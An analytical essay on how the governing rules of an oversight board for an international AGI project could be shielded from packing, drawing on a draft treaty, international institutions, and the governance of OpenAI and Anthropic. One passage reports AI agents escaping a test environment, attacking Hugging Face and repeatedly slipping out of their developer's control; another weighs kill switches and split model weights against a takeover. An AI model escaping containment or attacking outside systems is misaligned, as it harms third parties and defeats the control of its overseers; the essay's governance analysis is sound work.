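Suppose companies buy the whole 23%. Their shares carry no votes, and the appendix does not specify whether they still count towards the total. If they don't, the total falls from 100 points to 77, and the United States holds 52 of 77, or 67.5%. Under the rule in the appendix, it could then amend the treaty without any other country's agreement.

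The 10% for countries in good standing raises a similar question. Many of these countries would not be members or have invested anything, so they might have no representative on the board of governors to cast their votes. The possibilities are as follows:

| Equity left out of the count | Points counted | US share | Share of all nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% | 67% |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
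| The 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87% |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States reaches two thirds once the total falls to 78 points. For this to happen, companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points if the countries in good standing can vote, but 12 points would be enough if they can't.

MacAskill proposes selling the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. If the count leaves out unsold equity, the total on the first day is at most 77 points, low enough for the United States to amend the treaty alone before any new member joins. It could then abolish the two-thirds rule and stay in control even after other countries bought the remaining shares.

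These figures assume that the United States keeps exactly 52% and votes as a single bloc, and that the treaty follows the appendix. Under the rule in the main text, the United States would need the support of five other founders for any amendment, however the board counted the equity. The two versions may differ because of a slip in an early draft, but only the treaty itself, not the accompanying explanation, would bind governments.

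The appendix also leaves some important choices out of its list of major decisions. Excluding a willing country from membership needs a two-thirds majority, but setting the timing and price of share sales apparently does not. The United States could therefore use its simple majority to favour sales to companies over sales to countries, and so increase its own share of the votes. The list also omits the compute threshold above which members need the project's permission to train a model. The draft sets this threshold at 10<sup>27</sup> operations and lets the project change it. By raising the threshold, the United States could release its own companies from the permission requirement without amending the treaty.

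The rules for counting votes therefore need the same lock as the vote shares. One solution is to count all equity, including shares that carry no vote or that nobody has bought. The United States would then always need almost 15 more points, but this could make repairs very difficult. If companies held the 23% and countries in good standing could not vote, an amendment would need nearly all of the 15 points held by the other founders. If those points were split equally, any one of these eight founders could block it.

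Restoring the founders' vote is better, because it doesn't depend on who buys shares. The clause could read:

> An amendment needs two thirds of the votes that member states hold on the day of the vote, and the consent of at least six of the nine founding members. Non-voting and unsold equity does not count. The same procedure applies to any change in the equity shares, their terms of sale, the rules for counting votes, or this article.

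Under this wording, the United States could still sometimes meet the first condition alone, but never the second alone. If the rest of the plan is acceptable to the United States, this wording should be too, because it would keep its veto over amendments and its control of routine decisions.

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. MacAskill relies on physical obstacles instead, such as kill switches in the data centres and model weights split among the founders.

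### The IAEA's Board of Governors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows how hard it can be to change the size of a board once a treaty fixes it. On 1 October 1999, its General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, approved an amendment to enlarge its Board of Governors from 35 members to 43 to give more countries a chance to serve. More than 27 years later, the Board still has 35 members.

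An amendment to the IAEA's statute needs two thirds of the votes cast in the General Conference. Two thirds of all member states must then accept it through their own constitutional processes, after which it binds every member, including those that opposed it. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) reports 68 acceptances by June 2025, when 120 were needed. The Dutch government's treaty database records two more, from Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, which brings the total to 70.

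Most of the support came early. By the end of 2004, 41 states had accepted the amendment, but only eight have done so since the start of 2020. At that pace, the remaining 50 acceptances would take about 40 years. The United States, China, Russia and India have not accepted it.

The IAEA explains that the number of acceptances needed also rises as new states join. Fixing that number in 1999 would not have solved the problem, because the agency already had more than 120 members and seventy acceptances would be two thirds of only 105. The IAEA also describes two-thirds acceptance as only "a first step", so even 120 acceptances would not be enough on their own.

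The effort of accepting the larger Board is probably a bigger obstacle than opposition to it. Each government has to complete a domestic procedure for a change that may bring it little benefit, and doing nothing has the same effect as refusing. The statute can be changed, and members amended it in 1963, 1973 and 1989.

This slowness would protect an oversight board well against packing, because a government that wanted quick approval of a training run could not wait for dozens of countries to ratify new seats. But the same procedure would also block an enlargement that nearly everyone thought the board needed. If the treaty had nine founding members, far fewer governments would have to ratify a change, and the treaty could set a deadline for each of them to accept or refuse it.

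### The UN Security Council

The UN Security Council has changed size only once. In December 1963, the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats, increasing the Council from 11 members to 15. The UN had grown from 51 members to more than 110, largely because former colonies had become independent, and the new members wanted better representation.

The formal requirements for this amendment were stricter than for the IAEA's. Two thirds of all UN members had to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), so any one of those five could have blocked it. France and the Soviet Union had voted against it in the General Assembly, and the United States and Britain had abstained. Yet all five ratified it, and it took effect in August 1965, about 20 months after the vote.

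The comparison suggests that strong political pressure can matter more than the number of consents a treaty requires. The pressure worked partly because the amendment let the permanent members keep their seats and their power to veto the Council's substantive decisions. No later proposal to enlarge the Council has succeeded.

A state's veto over amendments protects a board from packing by anyone except that state, but it also lets the state keep whatever advantage it received at the start. MacAskill's draft gives the United States a majority, 52%, because of its dominance in AI. The US could use that majority to block any later reduction in its share, even if it had lost that dominance. The other founders would have the most bargaining power before they signed, when they could still ask for the US share to fall on a set date unless all the founders agreed to keep it.

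## Giving an outside authority the power to uphold the rules

The other parties to a treaty can protest when a government packs the board, but a protest doesn't fill an empty seat or remove someone who holds one unlawfully. A drafter can give those tasks to an outside guarantor. Some guarantors choose board members, while others, usually courts or public prosecutors, enforce the composition rules. A board can have both kinds, but they should be separate bodies, because a court that had chosen members would be a poor judge of whether their appointment was lawful.

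### What the drafter has to settle

The time limits below are illustrative.

| Question | Guarantor that fills seats | Guarantor that enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process? | Nobody needs to, because it must act whenever one of its seats falls empty | Any board member, any appointing authority, anyone wrongly kept out of a seat, or a fifth of the legislature |
| How fast must it act? | Within 30 days | A temporary order within a week and a final ruling within two months |
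| What follows? | Its choice takes office on a set date, without anyone's confirmation | The rightful member takes the seat, and any approval that depended on the unlawful vote lapses |
| Who replaces it? | The next office on a list in the text | A second court or prosecutor that can already act alone |

Courts normally can't act until someone brings a case. If only the government could bring one, a government that had packed the board would never face a challenge, so the right to sue has to be broad.

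The outside authority should have a short deadline to rule, because nobody can undo a training run and a late ruling does little good. While a case about a member's seat is pending, that member's vote should not count towards approving a run. Opponents could abuse this rule by filing weak cases to stall a run, which is another reason for a short deadline.

International arbitration already has a rule for replacing a guarantor that fails to act. Under the United Nations' model arbitration rules, if the body responsible for choosing an arbitrator refuses or fails to do so within 30 days, either side can ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to name another body to choose. It is harder to write a rule for replacing a guarantor that has been captured, because the two sides will disagree about whether capture has happened. The rule can instead apply when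 a court can confirm that a specific event has occurred, such as a government gaining the power to dismiss the guarantor's head.

### Bosnia and Herzegovina's Constitutional Court

Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution is part of the Dayton peace agreement, which ended the country's war in 1995. The constitution recognises two largely self-governing entities: the Federation, where most Bosniaks and Croats live, and Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs. Article VI gives the Constitutional Court nine judges. The Federation's House of Representatives selects four, Republika Srpska's assembly selects two, and the President of the European Court of Human Rights selects the other three, who cannot be citizens of Bosnia or of a neighbouring state.

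The President must first consult Bosnia's three-member presidency but doesn't need its agreement. The first judges had five-year terms. Later judges serve until they are 70, and only the other judges can remove one, by consensus.

The arrangement has kept any one community from controlling the Court, and the foreign judges have sometimes decided the outcome. In 2000 the three foreign judges and two Bosniak judges outvoted the two Croat and two Serb judges, and the Court ruled that Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs had equal constitutional status throughout the country. The ruling forced both entities to change their constitutions.

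Politicians in Republika Srpska object that foreigners can overrule Serb judges without the consent of anyone in Bosnia. They have a point about consent, since negotiators agreed on the constitution at a US air base and Bosnians never voted on it. Since 2019, the European Union has also asked Bosnia to address the issue of the international judges as part of preparing for membership.

The Dayton Agreement lets parliament pass a law changing how the three judges are selected, for appointments made more than five years after the first ones. Parliament has never done so, because a law needs support from both entities' representatives and they haven't agreed on a replacement. This disagreement protects the seats more than the text does. A guarantor's role needs to be as hard to change as the number of seats.

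Republika Srpska has often resisted the Court. In 2016 it held a referendum on its national holiday even though the Court had forbidden it. By June 2023 one of its two seats on the Court was empty, and the Court changed its procedure so that it could sit without any judge from Republika Srpska. The Republika Srpska assembly responded with a law declaring that the Court's rulings would not apply there.

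Christian Schmidt annulled this law as High Representative, an international official with the power to annul laws in Bosnia. Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, put it into effect anyway. In February 2025 a state court sentenced him to a year in prison and barred him from office for six years for defying Schmidt's decisions, and an appeal panel upheld the verdict that August. Republika Srpska's other seat had become vacant in early 2024. By the start of 2026, its assembly had filled neither seat, and its leaders still wanted the foreign judges removed.

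An outside appointing authority can stop a government from taking a seat, but it can't make the government fill its own seats. Empty domestic seats also raise the foreign share of the Court, which strengthens the complaint about foreign control. If two are empty and the other seats are full, that share rises from three in nine to three in seven. A fallback appointment rule for the domestic seats would help, although people who reject the Court would probably reject a judge chosen that way too.

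The number of outside seats on an oversight board should depend on how many votes approval takes. If approval takes six of nine votes, three outside members cannot stop a run that the other six support, but four could. Three would be enough if approval took seven votes. In either case, the outside members could block any run by voting together, so the objection about consent would be stronger than it is in Bosnia.

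### Cyprus and its three guarantor states

The constitution that Cyprus adopted at independence in 1960 divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots by fixed quotas. Greek Cypriots elected 35 of the 50 members of parliament and Turkish Cypriots elected the other 15. The cabinet had seven Greek Cypriots and three Turkish Cypriots. The Supreme Constitutional Court had one judge from each community and a neutral president, who could not be a citizen of Cyprus, Greece, Turkey or Britain. The constitution also declared its basic articles unamendable.

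In a separate treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the "state of affairs" that those articles created. If someone breached the treaty, the three had to consult each other. If they couldn't agree on joint action, each could act alone to restore that state of affairs. The treaty named no court to decide whether a breach had occurred, and it didn't list the permitted responses.

The Court broke down first. In April 1963 it ruled against both communities in a dispute over separate Turkish Cypriot town councils. The government did not carry out the ruling, and the Court's neutral president, the German law professor Ernst Forsthoff, resigned. The country's president and vice president came from different communities and led the two sides in the dispute, but they had to choose his successor jointly, and they never chose one.

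That November, President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments that would have abolished the two leaders' vetoes and brought public service quotas closer to each community's share of the population. Turkey rejected them. Fighting broke out in December, and Turkish Cypriots stopped taking part in the government. The two communities still disagree about whether the Turkish Cypriots left or were forced out. The three guarantors set up a joint truce force but did not restore the constitution.

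In 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup against Makarios, and Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded five days later. Its troops still hold more than a third of the island. The quotas are still in the constitution, but the 24 of parliament's now 80 seats that are reserved for Turkish Cypriots are empty.

Two of the guarantors each supported one side, so neither could enforce the rules neutrally. If states guarantee an oversight board, the treaty should require a court to find a breach before any of them acts, and should list what they may then do, such as stopping chip exports. The parties to a dispute should not have to agree on who replaces the neutral judge.

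### The attorneys general and OpenAI

A company's board can have a guarantor too. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a Delaware nonprofit and is based in California, and both states' attorneys general supervise charities. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

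The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sets out the terms in more detail:

- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It keeps this power as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only it can decide to give up. (Anthropic, a rival laboratory, gives a trust the power to choose some of its directors.)
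- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to create most other kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. Its chair cannot be a director of the company.
- Within a year, at least one more director of the nonprofit had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

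The memorandum doesn't fix the size of either board or of the committee, or specify who chooses the nonprofit's own directors. The nonprofit's board could presumably add members to the committee until the committee's majority changed, without breaking any of these terms. That would be the most serious gap for an oversight board.

The nonprofit isn't the only one that can remove directors. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that criticised the plan, reports that shareholders with two thirds of the votes can also remove a director. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, and they cannot choose the replacements.

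The nonprofit owned 26% of the company at the time. If votes follow ownership, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to reach two thirds of all votes. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Selling shares to the public could shrink the nonprofit's stake. If it fell to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their own votes.

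The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or an amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. The period starts only when the notice contains all the material facts, and the nonprofit pays for any experts the state hires to review it. The memorandum also requires advance notice of changes to the committee's authority, but it doesn't mention changes to the committee's membership. Delaware's broader requirement for notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" might cover those.

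Being notified of a change does not let either state veto it. If California thinks a change is harmful, it has to go to court, and 21 days is little time to get an order. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but it specifies no penalties and gives committee members and staff no right to sue. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum alone because both parties must agree in writing, though a later attorney general could release the company.

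Before the deal, Not For Private Gain warned that the attorneys general could protect OpenAI's mission only through the nonprofit's board, so a weak nonprofit would also weaken their supervision. California also has a financial interest in the company's success. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that AI brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California. Having two states involved reduces the risk from this conflict of interest, because each can investigate or sue without the other.

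OpenAI met the deadline for the second director about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, records that the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. The review objects that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors, all except Christiano and the committee's chair, still sit on the company's board too. If the nonprofit wanted to replace the company's leadership, most directors would be voting on themselves and their colleagues.

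The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the deal was announced, a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) now cites a little evidence, which is court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and met no pushback.

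In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes. The committee oversees both development and release, but the memorandum mentions halting only for releases, and these models were still in testing. An oversight board's governing text should also mention halting training and internal use.

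Both guarantors responded. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California opened an investigation in September and sued both the nonprofit and the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

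The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that no court has tested the allegations, and that OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the case may not settle how a court would enforce the terms on board seats. The state also sued four months after the attack, which would be too late to stop a training run.

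Even a board with clear legal power can lose to the people it depends on. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, report that nearly 670 of the 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and only one of his fellow directors, Adam D'Angelo, was on the new board. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. A company could not renegotiate a law as it might a contract, but this law would not have stopped OpenAI's staff from leaving.

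### Shared keys and kill switches

Guarantors who also control something the project needs don't have to rely on a court. Forethought's draft treaty for an international AGI project tries to give the founding states this kind of control. If this is technically feasible, the project would encrypt its model weights and distribute parts among the nine founding states, and nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of those states (six) agreed. The leaders of all nine would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. The stated purpose is to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI.

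If someone breaks the rules, a guarantor that holds keys only has to refuse to use them, while one without keys has to sue or impose sanctions. Any four of the nine states could keep the weights encrypted, even if the United States had a majority on the board of governors, because decryption depends on how many states consent, not on their equity shares. If the United States packed the board in breach of the treaty, the others could withhold their consent until it reversed the change.

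The proposal doesn't specify whether one state could use a kill switch alone. Suppose it could, and each of the nine had an independent 2% chance a year of using it for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute. The chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 17%. If two states had to act together, the chance that at least two would misuse it in the same year would be about 1%. But requiring two states would also give a government seizing a data centre more time to disable the switch.

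These obstacles are weaker inside the state they are meant to restrain, and half the project's computing power would be in the United States. Someone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a government that controls the building might copy them then. It could also train a new model with the project's staff and chips. Keys would probably delay a takeover and make it more obvious, which would give the other states time to cut off chip supplies.

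To protect the board's composition, the treaty must also specify when the keyholders should refuse to release the weights. It could let them release the weights only when the required number of lawfully appointed members have signed an approval, and name a court to settle disputes over seats. The officials who appoint board members should not also hold the keys, or a government that packed the board could use its own key to back that board's decisions. The treaty also has to cover states that leave. If four founders left with their parts of the key, the remaining five could never decrypt the weights, so the project should have to issue new parts before a withdrawal takes effect.

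## Requiring the board's own consent

A drafter can also require the board's consent for changes to its composition rules. A government that wanted to add seats to outvote the current members would then have to persuade them to agree first.

The board's say can take four forms:

| Right of the board | What it does against packing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To give its opinion | Delays the change and makes it public, but the government can ignore the answer | Parts of the bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board |
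| To be the only one who can propose a change | Nobody can add seats until the board asks for them | International Criminal Court, EU Court of Justice |
| To veto a change | Others can propose new seats, but the board can refuse them | Charter of Meta's Oversight Board |
| To choose its own successors | The government cannot use empty seats to change the majority | Dartmouth College, Anthropic's trust |

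Choosing successors protects only the seats that already exist, so a board with this right also needs a veto over new ones.

In a US statute, a clause requiring the board's consent to changes would be as weak as one requiring a two-thirds vote. It is stronger in a constitution, a treaty or a company's charter.

### Courts that must ask for more members

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. Part 4 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, sets the number of judges at 18. The Court's presidency, a president and two vice-presidents whom the judges elect, "may propose an increase in the number of judges" and must give its reasons. The increase passes if two thirds of all the member states approve it.

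The same clause makes it hard to shrink the Court. Only the presidency can propose a reduction, and only after an earlier increase. The number of judges can never be reduced below 18, and it falls only as judges' terms end. In a commentary on the statute, McDermott (2016) traces the clause to the workload problems of earlier war crimes tribunals, so its drafters were probably more concerned with staffing than with court-packing.

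The member states can still change the number of judges without the presidency by amending the treaty, but seven eighths of them would have to ratify the amendment. The larger gap is in Article 122, which lets two thirds of the states change the length of judges' terms or the procedure for removing them. This requires neither a proposal from the Court nor ratification. Drafters should therefore require an oversight board's consent to change any composition rule they have decided to lock.

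The EU has a similar rule for its advocates general, who advise the Court of Justice on cases but do not vote on the judgments. *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the Court eight advocates general. The Council, which represents the member governments, can increase that number by a unanimous vote if the Court requests it.

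The Court of Justice of the European Union asked for three more Advocates-General on 16 January 2013 so it could keep providing opinions without slowing down its cases. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 25 June 2013 increasing the number of Advocates-General* (2013) granted the request about five months later, with one post starting that July and two in October 2015. The enlargement of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board is still unfinished after more than 27 years.

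However, the EU governments had settled the matter years earlier. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Declaration on Article 252* (2016) reproduces their promise to agree if the Court ever asked for exactly three more advocates general, along with a deal that gave Poland a permanent post. The episode shows that requiring a board's consent need not slow a change the board wants, but not whether the Court would have resisted advocates general it did not want.

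If only the board can propose changes to its size and selection rules, it can block a needed change by doing nothing. With a veto, someone else can propose the change, and the board has to refuse it openly to block it. A veto with a deadline and a recorded vote is therefore the better choice for an oversight board.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Trustees run the trust that pays for the board. The board's charter (2023) allows an amendment only if most of the individual trustees approve it, "with the agreement of Meta and a majority of the board".

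The charter of Meta's Oversight Board sets a range of 11 to 40 members. Meta helped choose the first members but withdrew from the process as their first terms ended. The board announced in 2023 that it would be solely responsible for choosing future members. It also controls its own size within the charter's range. It decided to stop at 26 members instead of the 40 it had expected, and informed Meta afterwards.

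The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) add more detailed rules, with a different amendment procedure for each part:

- **Members, terms and voting.** Two thirds of the board can amend these rules with the trustees' consent. Changes to the procedure for reviewing cases also need Meta's consent.
- **Meta's duties.** Meta can amend these after consulting the board, but needs the consent of two thirds of the members to take away a power the board already has.
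- **The trust.** The trustees can amend this part with the consent of Meta and the trust company that administers the trust. The board has no vote.
- **The amendment procedure itself.** The trustees can amend this after merely consulting the board and Meta, although they need Meta's consent to remove any of Meta's powers.

The last rule lets the trustees get around the first in two steps. They could remove the requirement for the board's two-thirds vote, then rewrite the rules on members. The charter would still limit them, because the bylaws cannot contradict it, but it covers much less than the bylaws do. The charter also ranks below the trust agreement and the agreement that governs the board's operating company. A consent clause protects a board only if changes to every document that outranks it require the same consent.

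The trustees formally appoint the members whom the board selects, and can reject them. Meta selects the trustees, and the bylaws allow three to six individuals. If there were three and two of them opposed Meta, Meta could appoint three more and have a 4 to 2 majority without amending anything. The new majority could reject the board's candidates but could not appoint its own. It could also remove members for breaching the code of conduct, though not for their decisions about content.

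The bylaws also provide that any consent they require "shall not be unreasonably withheld". On an AGI board, a government that wanted more seats could use this clause to argue that the board had no right to refuse them.

A right to consent does not guarantee the board funding or cases either. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, a 2026 report based on unnamed sources, describes large cuts that year, plans for more in 2027 and 2028, and a warning that funding might then stop. It also reports that Meta was referring fewer cases. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, the board's co-chair, announced that Meta had committed money through 2028. The board's funding is therefore secure for about two years, whatever its charter provides.

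### How many members must consent

The board's consent to a change should require at least as many votes as approving a training run. Suppose approving a run takes six votes on a nine-seat board, and the government has five supporters, one too few. If a simple majority can consent to adding a tenth seat, those five can do so, and the government can fill the seat with a sixth supporter.

As with approvals, the drafter should set the voting threshold as a share of all the seats. The bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board define a majority as more than half of the members present. With 26 members, the quorum is 14, so eight people could choose a new member.

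Neither precaution helps if the government appoints the members and can wait for enough seats to become vacant. Once it fills those seats with supporters, they will control the veto.

### Dartmouth College

In 1769 a royal charter created Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. It fixed the number of trustees at twelve and let them choose their own successors. In 1816, after the trustees had dismissed the college's president and a different party had won the state elections, the legislature raised the number to twenty-one and authorized the governor and his council to fill the nine new seats. It also created a board of overseers that could veto the trustees' decisions. When too few trustees attended for the enlarged board to act, the legislature lowered the quorum to nine.

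The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's secretary, who had joined the other side and kept the college's charter, seal and records. In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court ruled for the trustees by five votes to one. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the charter was a contract, and the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. New Hampshire therefore could not rewrite the charter without the trustees' consent.

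The Dartmouth College ruling would do little to protect a government's oversight board. Chief Justice Marshall treated the college as a private charity and accepted that a legislature may reorganise public institutions. The Constitution's ban on laws impairing contracts also applies only to the states, so it does not restrain Congress.

Even private bodies have much less protection now. In a separate opinion, Justice Joseph Story pointed out that a state could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it. States began to do so, first in individual charters and then in general laws that covered every new corporation. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, has such a law. A company can still use its charter to protect a safety board from executives and shareholders, but not reliably from the state that granted the charter.

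### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lets a trust choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as having five members with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, the existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has only the right to be consulted, the weakest of the four rights over the trust's membership.

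The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that these shares let the trust elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The trust has now appointed most of the board, as Anthropic announced when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became the seventh director.

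The trust can also remove the directors it elects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, though those directors could presumably do so together. The trust is not an oversight board, because it does not approve training runs.

OpenAI's nonprofit can lose its right to appoint directors only if it gives up the right itself, but Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. They can do this if "sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders agree", in Anthropic's words, quoted by AI Lab Watch, a site that assesses AI companies' safety practices. Anthropic had not disclosed the percentages when AI Lab Watch published its criticism, and the site worried that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might reach them easily. It also said that the mere threat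 of using this power could keep the trustees from doing anything the shareholders disliked.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has changed who could overrule the trust. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the ordinary shares together will have the other 49.9%. If those votes also decide changes to the trust, outside investors cannot change it without the founders.

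Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule its trust if they act together, as Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees hold a separate class of shares, which NDTV Profit describes as carrying votes only on limited matters, presumably including whether to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

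In a filing quoted by The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic defends the arrangement partly on the grounds that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Morley and colleagues, in an account quoted by AI Lab Watch, call the power to overrule the trustees "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders. Some outside check is reasonable for a body that picks its own successors. AI Lab Watch accepts that other groups should perhaps have power over the trust and objects mainly to the secrecy.

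The new share structure deals with the worry about investors, but the trust is still weak in a dispute between the trustees and the company's leaders, which is the dispute that matters most for safety. The founders include the chief executive and the president, and employees are not a very independent check on them, as the revolt of OpenAI's staff in 2023 showed. An oversight board's charter should reserve the power to overrule the board for people outside the project, and state the exact share of votes they need.

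### The board as judge in its own case

If a board can veto changes to its composition rules, its members have a personal interest in the outcome. They may refuse a reform because it would reduce their own influence, and say they are defending the board's independence. Critics accused India's Supreme Court of this in 2015.

India's constitution has the president appoint Supreme Court judges after "consultation" with the chief justice and other judges. In 1993 the Court ruled that the judges' view must normally prevail, and a small group of senior judges, known as the collegium, has since selected new judges in private. A drafter who wants an oversight board to have only an advisory role should therefore state that its opinion is not binding.

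In 2014 Parliament amended the constitution to replace the collegium with a commission of six. Three were senior judges, including the chief justice. The others were the law minister and two "eminent persons" chosen jointly by the prime minister, the chief justice and the leader of the opposition. Under the accompanying statute, any two members could block a candidate. The amendment passed both chambers with almost no opposition, and the required half of the state legislatures ratified it.

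The Court struck it down by four votes to one in *Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association v. Union of India* (2015). Under Indian case law, Parliament cannot destroy the constitution's "basic structure", even by amendment. The majority held that judicial independence is part of that structure and requires judges to have the decisive say in appointments. The commission would have taken that say away, because two members who were not judges could have blocked a candidate whom all three judges supported.

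The judges had some reason to be afraid, because in 1973 the government had passed over three senior judges for chief justice after they ruled against it. But every judge who could have heard the 2015 case belonged to the court whose power was at stake. The dissenting judge, Jasti Chelameswar, criticised the collegium's secrecy. Two months later the Court itself accepted that the collegium needed improvement and asked the government to draft a new procedure.

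The Indian judges could both choose their successors and prevent anyone from changing that arrangement. An oversight board should not have both powers, particularly if its first members all come from one side. If it has a veto over the composition rules, someone else should appoint its members. The veto also shouldn't cover changes that benefit members, such as longer terms or higher pay, because the board would have an incentive to agree to them.

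### Why members may refuse a useful change

Members who care only about the quality of the board's decisions can still have a reason to refuse a good reform. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2012) explains why. In its model, the people who hold power today decide who will hold it tomorrow, as club members do when they vote on admitting someone. They judge a change by where it will eventually lead. An arrangement is stable if no group with enough votes to replace it prefers another arrangement that is itself stable.

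Suppose Anna and Ben are the only members of a board that decides by majority and must have at least two members. Any change currently needs both their votes. They could add Chloe, who has expertise the board lacks. The board makes ten decisions a year, and the table uses invented numbers to show how many each person would consider right.

| Members | Anna | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 5 | 5 | 3 |
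| Anna, Ben and Chloe | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben and Chloe | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Anna and Chloe agree on so little that neither would want a board of just the two of them.

All three people prefer the board of three to the present board. But on a board of three, two votes are enough to change the membership, and Ben and Chloe would both gain by removing Anna. The board would then stay as it was, because any further change would need both their votes and they would already have the board they like best.

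Anna is therefore choosing between 5 good decisions every year if she refuses, and 7 in the first year followed by 2 in each later year if she accepts. Over two years, refusing gives her 10 and accepting gives her 9. Over five years, the totals are 25 and 15. She refuses, and the board still lacks the expertise it needs. Ben could promise not to remove her, but he would gain by breaking the promise.

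Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that people know each other's preferences and care a lot about the future. If Anna cared only about the next year, she would accept. Real board members know less about what a newcomer would do, but they can still see who would gain the votes to make the next change.

The result depends on how easily the enlarged board can remove a member. If removing Anna required all three votes, the board of three would be stable, and she would agree to add Chloe because she would get 7 good decisions a year instead of 5. Locking the other composition rules can therefore make members more willing to accept a useful change in the number of seats.

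If a nine-seat oversight board needs six votes to approve a training run, any four members can block one. Under a proposal to add two seats and keep the requirement at six votes, blocking a run would take six members, so the cautious ones have good reason to refuse. If the proposal also raises the requirement to eight votes, four members can still block a run, and the cautious ones have much less to lose by agreeing.

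## Preventing the first appointees from locking in their side

Making the composition rules hard to change protects whoever is on the board at the time. If one party fills all nine seats and then makes the rules very hard to change, the result is much the same as packing the board, except that its opponents can no longer pack it in turn. The drafter therefore has to treat the first members as a separate problem.

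### Britain's Peerage Bill

In December 1711 Queen Anne's Tory ministers lacked a majority in the House of Lords for the peace they were negotiating with France, so the queen created twelve new peers. The Whigs, who governed under her successor, George I, responded in 1719 with a bill to prevent a repeat. Their more immediate worry was that the king's heir, who had sided with a rival group of Whigs, could fill the Lords with his own supporters once he took the throne.

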